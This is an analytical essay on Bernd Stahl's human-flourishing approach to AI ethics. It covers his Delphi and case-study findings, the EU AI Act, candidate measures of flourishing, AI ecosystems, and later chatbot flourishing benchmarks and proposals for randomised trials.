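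The experts in the Delphi study were less keen on legislation. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the panel rated 52 possible measures in the second round, which had 26 usable responses, and placed no legislative option among the top 15. In the third round, with 43 responses, experts most often chose better methods for testing AI systems, followed by frameworks and guidelines. The ratings combined how desirable, feasible and probable each measure was, so the low scores for legislation may partly reflect doubts about whether governments would act. SHERPA still recommended stronger EU regulation.

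The third class contains what the article calls metaphysical questions: whether a machine could become conscious, whether AI could improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people (usually called superintelligence), and whether implants and other technologies would change human nature. The article takes no position on whether such developments are likely or even possible. It includes them mainly because they are prominent in science fiction, the media and, increasingly, policy debates. They did not come up in the case studies, although some scenarios came close to raising them, and only two Delphi responses mentioned an "awakening" of AI.

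Stahl and colleagues consider this class the most difficult to govern and do not assign it to any one level. They suggest watching for early warning signs, and they think theology may be the best place to discuss some of the hopes of transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the human body. But the label "metaphysical" covers very different problems. Whether a machine has experiences is at least partly a philosophical question, while whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than they are is largely a technical and political one that would matter just as much if the system had no experiences. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that questions about general AI are partly technical and empirical, but they keep them in the same class.

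The other classes overlap too. The first class depends on what causes a problem and the second on where its effects appear, so one problem can easily belong to both. For example, if a recruitment system rejects women because a company rarely hired them in the past, the cause is biased data and the effects appear in an unequal labour market. Stahl and colleagues accept that privacy fits all three classes and that other schemes are possible. Ryan and colleagues, who worked with the same ten cases, sort issues by how long it may take to address them. Their short-, medium- and long-term groups resemble the article's three classes, but they discuss discrimination in both the short- and medium-term groups. In the book, Stahl combines the case studies and the survey into a longer list of 39 issues. He keeps the three classes and links them to different meanings of "AI".

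### How common the social issues were

The article states that issues in the second class "constitute the majority", though the majority is small, at 14 of 26. These issues are economic consequences, employment, fairness, freedom, human contact, individual autonomy, inequality, integrity, justice, ownership of data, military and criminal use, power asymmetries, responsibility and sustainability.

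In this figure, an issue that came up once counts as much as one that came up in every case. The article does not give a total for how often the 14 issues in the second class appeared, but they account for only 46 of the 127 marks in its table. On average, each of these 14 issues came up in about three cases, and each of the other 12 in nearly seven.

The result depends partly on where the boundary between the classes lies. Access to AI systems, human rights and trust have no explicit class in the article. In the paper on organisational responses, access and human rights count as issues of living in a digital world, and Ryan and colleagues discuss trust among their medium-term issues. The table below, calculated from the article's marks, shows the result with these issues included in the second class.

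| Issues in the second class | Kinds of issue (of 26) | Appearances (of 127) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 14 named in the article | 14 (54%) | 46 (36%) |
| Also access to systems and human rights | 16 (62%) | 56 (44%) |
| Also trust | 17 (65%) | 63 (50%) |

Even on the most generous count, the social issues make up just under half of all appearances. The number of kinds of issue also depends on how the researchers labelled them, since they could have merged fairness with justice, or privacy with the use of personal data. The claim that the social issues range widely is well supported, but the organisations talked more consistently about data and the reliability of their systems. This doesn't make the social issues less important. Companies have legal duties to protect data and few incentives to worry about their industry's power, so their employees may be poorly placed to notice some of the problems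 that matter most to everyone else.

### What the study can support

Ryan and colleagues say that no case represents its whole industry. They wanted a wide variety of views, and 22 interviews can be enough for that purpose. But the cases are uneven. Two had only one interviewee each. In three cases the researchers interviewed only technical staff, and in two others they interviewed nobody with a technical background. One case took place in a telecommunications company's cybersecurity department, so security was very likely to come up. The Dutch energy company used no AI and only a limited amount of big data.

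The survey has similar limits. SHERPA recruited many of the experts through its own stakeholder board, contact list and partners' networks, so they probably knew the academic debate already. Most were European. In the article, the researchers admit that their European focus led them to take strong data protection law for granted, which may be one reason privacy was so prominent.

The study did not measure flourishing, which is its most important limit for Stahl's larger argument. According to the article, the researchers wanted to know whether AI's influence on flourishing was noticeable in practice, but they reported no evidence on whether any system made anyone's life better or worse. They counted anything their interviewees or the literature described as an ethical issue as one. Flourishing enters the analysis only later, as the purpose that governance should serve.

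The study also did not compare an approach based on flourishing with one based on principles. Researchers could have given the same cases to two groups, one using each approach, and checked whether they noticed different problems or reached different decisions. The 26 issues look much like a list of principles. Transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, trust and sustainability appear both in the study's list and among the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines. A researcher who had started from those principles could have produced a very similar table. The study supports the view that people need to interpret general terms in context, which defenders of principles also accept, but it gives no independent reason to prefer flourishing.

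### Changes since 2021

After the article appeared, the EU passed its AI Act, which has banned certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, since February 2025 and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The Act also provides for public bodies to assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, which turns one of the article's suggestions for organisations into a legal duty. Legislators chose the kind of measure that the Delphi panel had rated poorly.

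The Act also covers some issues in the third class. Since August 2025 it has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it allows the European Commission to fine them from August 2026. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control among these risks. Machine consciousness is still an open question, but some developers now treat it as a practical concern. Anthropic, an American AI company, began a research programme in 2025 on whether the welfare of its models might matter morally. By 2026 companies and governments were discussing superintelligence as a matter of policy, so similar interviews today would probably not leave the third class empty.

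## How flourishing could be measured and put into practice

Stahl wants people to check AI against the aim of human flourishing, which requires some way to tell whether AI is helping. In the book's seventh chapter, he admits that no agreed method exists for assessing this. He doubts that numbers can fully capture something so complex, and leaves open whether anyone should try to measure it at all. But measurements drive many policies, and he thinks that even imperfect figures would help to engage decision-makers who are used to them. The benefits may outweigh the disagreements that the figures would cause.

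### Four existing measures

Stahl suggests adapting existing measures. His candidates are Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the Human Development Index, the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and human rights. A hypothetical supermarket chain can illustrate how they differ. The chain uses AI to set its employees' shifts and changes them at short notice to match expected customer numbers.

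Nussbaum's list belongs to the capability approach, which she and Amartya Sen developed to judge well-being by what people are able to do and be. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum names ten capabilities that people need in order to flourish: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; a connection to animals and nature; play; and control over one's environment. Researchers who used this list to study the supermarket would notice that employees could no longer plan their weeks or count on seeing friends, even if their pay had not changed. They would find it harder to say how much each loss mattered, or whether extra hours made up for it. Stahl cites economists who tested how reliably they could measure Nussbaum's capabilities and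 concluded that their models could capture only some obstacles to flourishing.

The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index grew out of the same approach. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person into one figure for each country. Stahl finds it plausible that researchers could easily tailor the index to AI, but this seems optimistic. The supermarket's software would not noticeably change a national average. Even if AI improved medicine or schooling across a country, researchers would struggle to separate its effect from those of other changes. The index also leaves out friendship, free time and autonomy.

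The Sustainable Development Goals are 17 aims that the UN's members adopted in 2015, on matters such as poverty, health, work and climate. Assessing a system against them would cover effects beyond its users, including the energy it consumes. The goals are uncontroversial because governments have already agreed on them, but they set targets for countries rather than products and have little to do with whether people find their lives meaningful. They can also conflict, as Stahl acknowledges. The scheduling software might advance one goal by helping the supermarket waste less food but set back another by making its jobs worse.

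Human rights are more useful for identifying what nobody may do to people. An assessment based on them would examine, for example, whether the software discriminates against mothers or monitors employees too closely. Courts can enforce some of these rights. But rights set only a minimum, so a company could respect all of them and still make its employees' work lonely and dull.

All of these measures share part of the problem that Stahl found in principles. Nussbaum's capabilities and the UN's goals are also unranked lists, so they don't settle what to do when two items conflict. The Human Development Index combines its three components, but its designers chose to weight them equally, and another formula would rank countries differently.

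Still, most of these measures describe how people's lives are going, while principles such as transparency mostly describe how a system should work or how its makers should behave. A company can make a system transparent by publishing thorough documentation, but it can't make its employees healthier that way. Stahl gives up some of this advantage when he suggests narrowing flourishing to specific indicators, such as progress on human rights. A government following this advice could start from human rights without mentioning flourishing.

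### From single systems to ecosystems

Measuring the supermarket's software on its own would also miss much of what causes the problem. Short notice may suit the chain because its rivals do the same, because labour law allows it and because customers expect every checkout to be open. Stahl uses the term "AI ecosystem" for the interdependent technologies, organisations, people and rules through which AI develops. The metaphor comes from 1990s business research on how companies compete, cooperate and evolve together.

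Stahl's main reason for the move, given in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI* (2021), is that ethical problems come from people using a technology in organisations and societies, never from the technology by itself. He also finds the word "AI" too broad, because it covers everything from particular machine-learning techniques to fictional general intelligence, and too narrow, because it leaves out technologies such as quantum computing. He expected the focus on AI to peak and another topic to replace it. That has not happened, but his main reason doesn't depend on the forecast.

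Ecosystems are hard to steer because a change in one place can have unexpected effects elsewhere. If a law required two weeks' notice of shifts, the supermarket might replace some of its employees with agency workers. In the book, Stahl concludes that anyone who intervenes needs a clear boundary around the ecosystem, enough technical and ethical knowledge within it, and governance flexible enough to reverse a mistake.

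The boundary is the weakest of these, because it depends on who draws it. The supermarket could count its shops and customers as the ecosystem and leave out its employees' children. Stahl recognises that boundaries are human decisions and asks people to state the values behind them. Stahl (2022) mentions another danger of the metaphor among the limitations of *Responsible innovation ecosystems*. Species in nature survive or die out without deserving to, but people who think of an industry as an ecosystem may come to regard whatever survives in it as justified.

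### Stahl's practical proposals

The book's recommendations are deliberately general, and Stahl warns that nobody can carry them out as they stand. The most promising one concerns research funding. Research projects usually have a separate ethics review at the start, based on the biomedical model. Stahl wants reviewers to treat ethics as part of scientific excellence, so that a proposal's intended consequences, risk analysis and plans for handling expected problems help determine whether it gets funded. This would address his complaint that ethics committees don't ask what a project is for, since people who can withhold money would ask that question. It would have less effect on companies that pay for their own research.

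Stahl also wants a shared base of knowledge about AI's benefits and risks. Centres of AI research would include experts in ethics, technical standards would cover ethical matters, and teaching would run from primary school to postdoctoral work. Simple labels, like those for energy use or nutrition, could give the public some of this knowledge. Flourishing would be harder to label than energy use because it has no unit of measurement. A label could more easily show how far a system acts without human control, and Stahl points to the six levels that engineers already use for self-driving vehicles.

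Knowledge doesn't settle which risks are worth taking, so Stahl wants permanent arrangements for involving the people affected. He admits it is hard to decide how often to consult them and how much to spend on it.

Stahl's last proposal is about "meta-responsibility", the responsibility for seeing that the other responsibilities in an ecosystem are assigned, aligned and met. When he wrote the book, the European Commission wanted to strengthen the network of existing regulators, while the European Parliament proposed a new agency for AI. Stahl draws on a plan by Doteveryone, a British non-profit, for an Office for Responsible Technology. The office would lend technical expertise to existing regulators, organise public debate and make sure people harmed by technology could obtain redress. Stahl supports the idea but would not give all these tasks to one organisation, which could become slow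 and bureaucratic. The EU has since created an AI Office within the Commission, which works alongside national authorities.

Inside a company, a "digital officer" could have a similar role. Stahl models the role on the data protection officer, whom the company pays but whose duties come from data protection rules rather than the company's interests. But a digital officer would have no equivalent law to cite when objecting to a project. One who thought the supermarket's shifts were bad for people's lives could offer only an opinion, unless someone had first turned flourishing into rules. Stahl later added another worry, that colleagues might see ethics as the officer's job and ignore it themselves.

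### Flourishing in Stahl's later work

After the book, Stahl gradually shifted his focus from flourishing to responsibility. *Responsible innovation ecosystems* mentions human flourishing only once in the main text. It bases its argument instead on responsible research and innovation (RRI), and uses the UN's goals as an example of aims people already accept.

This change may be partly because Stahl was writing for researchers who study innovation, and RRI was closer to their field than Aristotle's philosophy was. These researchers had paid little attention to ethics. In a database search, Stahl found 1,258 publications on "innovation ecosystems", of which only nine also used a word such as "ethics" or "ethical".

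By 2023 Stahl's central question was who is responsible for what AI does. An ecosystem cannot be held responsible, because it has no awareness and cannot respond to punishment or reward. He therefore calls an ecosystem responsible if the responsibilities of the people and organisations in it support each other. For example, when a bank uses AI to detect fraud, a developer may have to reduce bias in the system, the developer's employer has to obey data protection law, and a financial regulator has to set and enforce requirements. Stahl still hoped that such arrangements would support "human and environmental wellbeing", but he no longer used the term human flourishing.

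Stahl's *From Corporate Digital Responsibility to Responsible Digital Ecosystems* (2024) keeps responsibility as the organising idea. Flourishing appears in none of the headings, and the references include neither the 2021 book nor Bynum's essay on flourishing ethics. Flourishing no longer looks like the foundation of the argument, though Stahl may still hold it as an aim.

The change makes Stahl's approach easier to apply, since it is simpler to find out who is responsible for a system than whether people are flourishing. But it also weakens what was most distinctive about the book. For example, software that predicts which employees will organise a union could be a bad idea even if everyone involved knew their duties and carried them out well. In *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, published a few months after the book, Stahl predicted that principles would probably remain important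 for guiding ethical reflection.

### Scoring a chatbot's answers

Other researchers have since tried to measure flourishing directly. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well language models support a good life. They started from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, rather than from Stahl, whom they don't cite.

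The benchmark has 1,229 questions in seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a fixed correct answer. The others ask for advice, for example on what to do after overhearing a colleague's prejudiced remark. Another language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scores the advice in the role of an expert in one dimension. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable, and its answers produce a score from 0 to 100. Harmful or useless advice gets zero. Judges for the other dimensions also score the advice if they classify it as relevant to their dimension. For example, if a model answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting a talk with the family, the relationships judge may score that answer too.

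Each dimension therefore has three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on its own questions and one for relevant advice on other dimensions' questions. The researchers take the geometric mean of each dimension's three scores, then combine the seven results in the same way, by multiplying them and taking the seventh root. A low score pulls a geometric mean down more than it would an ordinary average.

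Suppose a model scores 80 in six dimensions and 40 in the seventh:

- arithmetic mean: (6 × 80 + 40) ÷ 7 = 74.3
- geometric mean: (80⁶ × 40)^(1/7) = 72.5

The penalty is small here and becomes severe only when a score is very low. If the seventh score were 5, the arithmetic mean would be 69.3 and the geometric mean 53.8. Hilliard and colleagues write that the method stops strength in one area from masking weakness in another, but it does so only partly. A model with six scores of 90 and one of 40 gets 80.2, slightly more than one that scores 80 in everything.

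The researchers tested 28 models once each. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and xAI's Grok 3 with 67. No model reached 90 in every dimension, the researchers' threshold for strong alignment, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. On average, the models did best on finances, with 81, and worst on faith, with 35.

These scores may not measure flourishing well. Many of the health questions test knowledge of anatomy and medicine, and the character questions with fixed answers ask what is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards of 2020. Autonomy, which Bynum considers the key to flourishing, is not one of the seven dimensions. The judges may also reward advice that merely sounds good. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, got 23% of the factual health questions right, about the same as guessing, but the judges gave its health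 advice 88, close to the 92 they gave o3. Hilliard and colleagues planned to compare the judges' marks with those of human experts but had not yet done so.

### Choosing a standard

To measure flourishing, researchers must decide what it includes, as the faith dimension shows. VanderWeele regards religious community as one path to flourishing, along with family, work and education, but not as a component of it. Gloo, the American technology company that directed the research, added faith partly because surveys by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, found that people with an active faith tend to flourish more. That finding is a reason to see faith as a cause of flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues also give a better reason for including faith, that many believers regard communion with God as central to a good life. An atheist would disagree. Including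 faith lowered o3's score from 78 to 72.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Gloo's researchers cut the benchmark to 807 questions and tested 20 models in December 2025. They scored the models first by general criteria and then by Christian ones, using the same questions and formula both times. The average score was 78 under the general criteria and 61 under the Christian ones. The drop was largest on faith, from 79 to 48, and smallest on health, from 80 to 75.

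One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer recommended keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and allowing time, because letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This answer scored well on the general criteria but poorly on the Christian ones, which favoured an answer that cited the Bible's call to forgive and suggested prayer. The lower mark reflects a different view of what forgiveness is for, not necessarily bad advice.

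Scores also depend on the choice of questions and marking rules. OpenAI's o3 scored 72 on the original benchmark and 84 by the general criteria of the revised one, a difference probably due more to the test than to the model. The Christian paper concludes that no such evaluation is neutral. This is a problem for Stahl, who hoped that people could endorse flourishing without committing to a particular way of life. That may be possible while the aim stays general, but someone who writes a marking scheme has to choose a particular view of flourishing.

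### From answers to people's lives

All of these scores measure what models write, not how it affects readers. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that studying whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following them over time.

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, recommend evaluating AI products by their effects on users' flourishing, ideally in randomised trials. They suggest a questionnaire already used in many countries, with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers access to an AI companion, ask everyone the 12 questions before and some months afterwards, and compare the changes. Self-reports can be unreliable, but such a trial would provide much better evidence than a language model's opinion of the companion's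 answers.

VanderWeele and Teubner's review covers what language models say, how companies design products, how people use them, and how AI affects human knowledge and people's development as persons. They argue that many of AI's benefits are means to other ends, while many of its threats are to parts of flourishing itself, such as reasoning, creativity and friendship. They want chatbots to send users back to other people more often, and companies to stop developing most or all chatbots designed for relationships. The second proposal goes beyond their evidence, since they also call for studies of how such chatbots affect loneliness in the long run. They describe flourishing benchmarks as a valuable step forward and cite the one from Gloo. VanderWeele discloses that he has received consulting fees from Gloo.

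Laukkonen and colleagues propose in *Positive Alignment* that users and communities choose the goals that an AI system helps them pursue. Benchmarks that rank all models on one scale would then become less useful, because a model that suits one community's goals may not suit another's.

Even a good trial would miss some effects. VanderWeele and Teubner point out that if many people turn to chatbots for company, those who avoid chatbots may also have fewer chances to form relationships. Comparing users with non-users could miss this harm because it would affect both groups. Such community-wide effects are a good reason to study ecosystems, as Stahl proposes, but they are also the hardest to measure.
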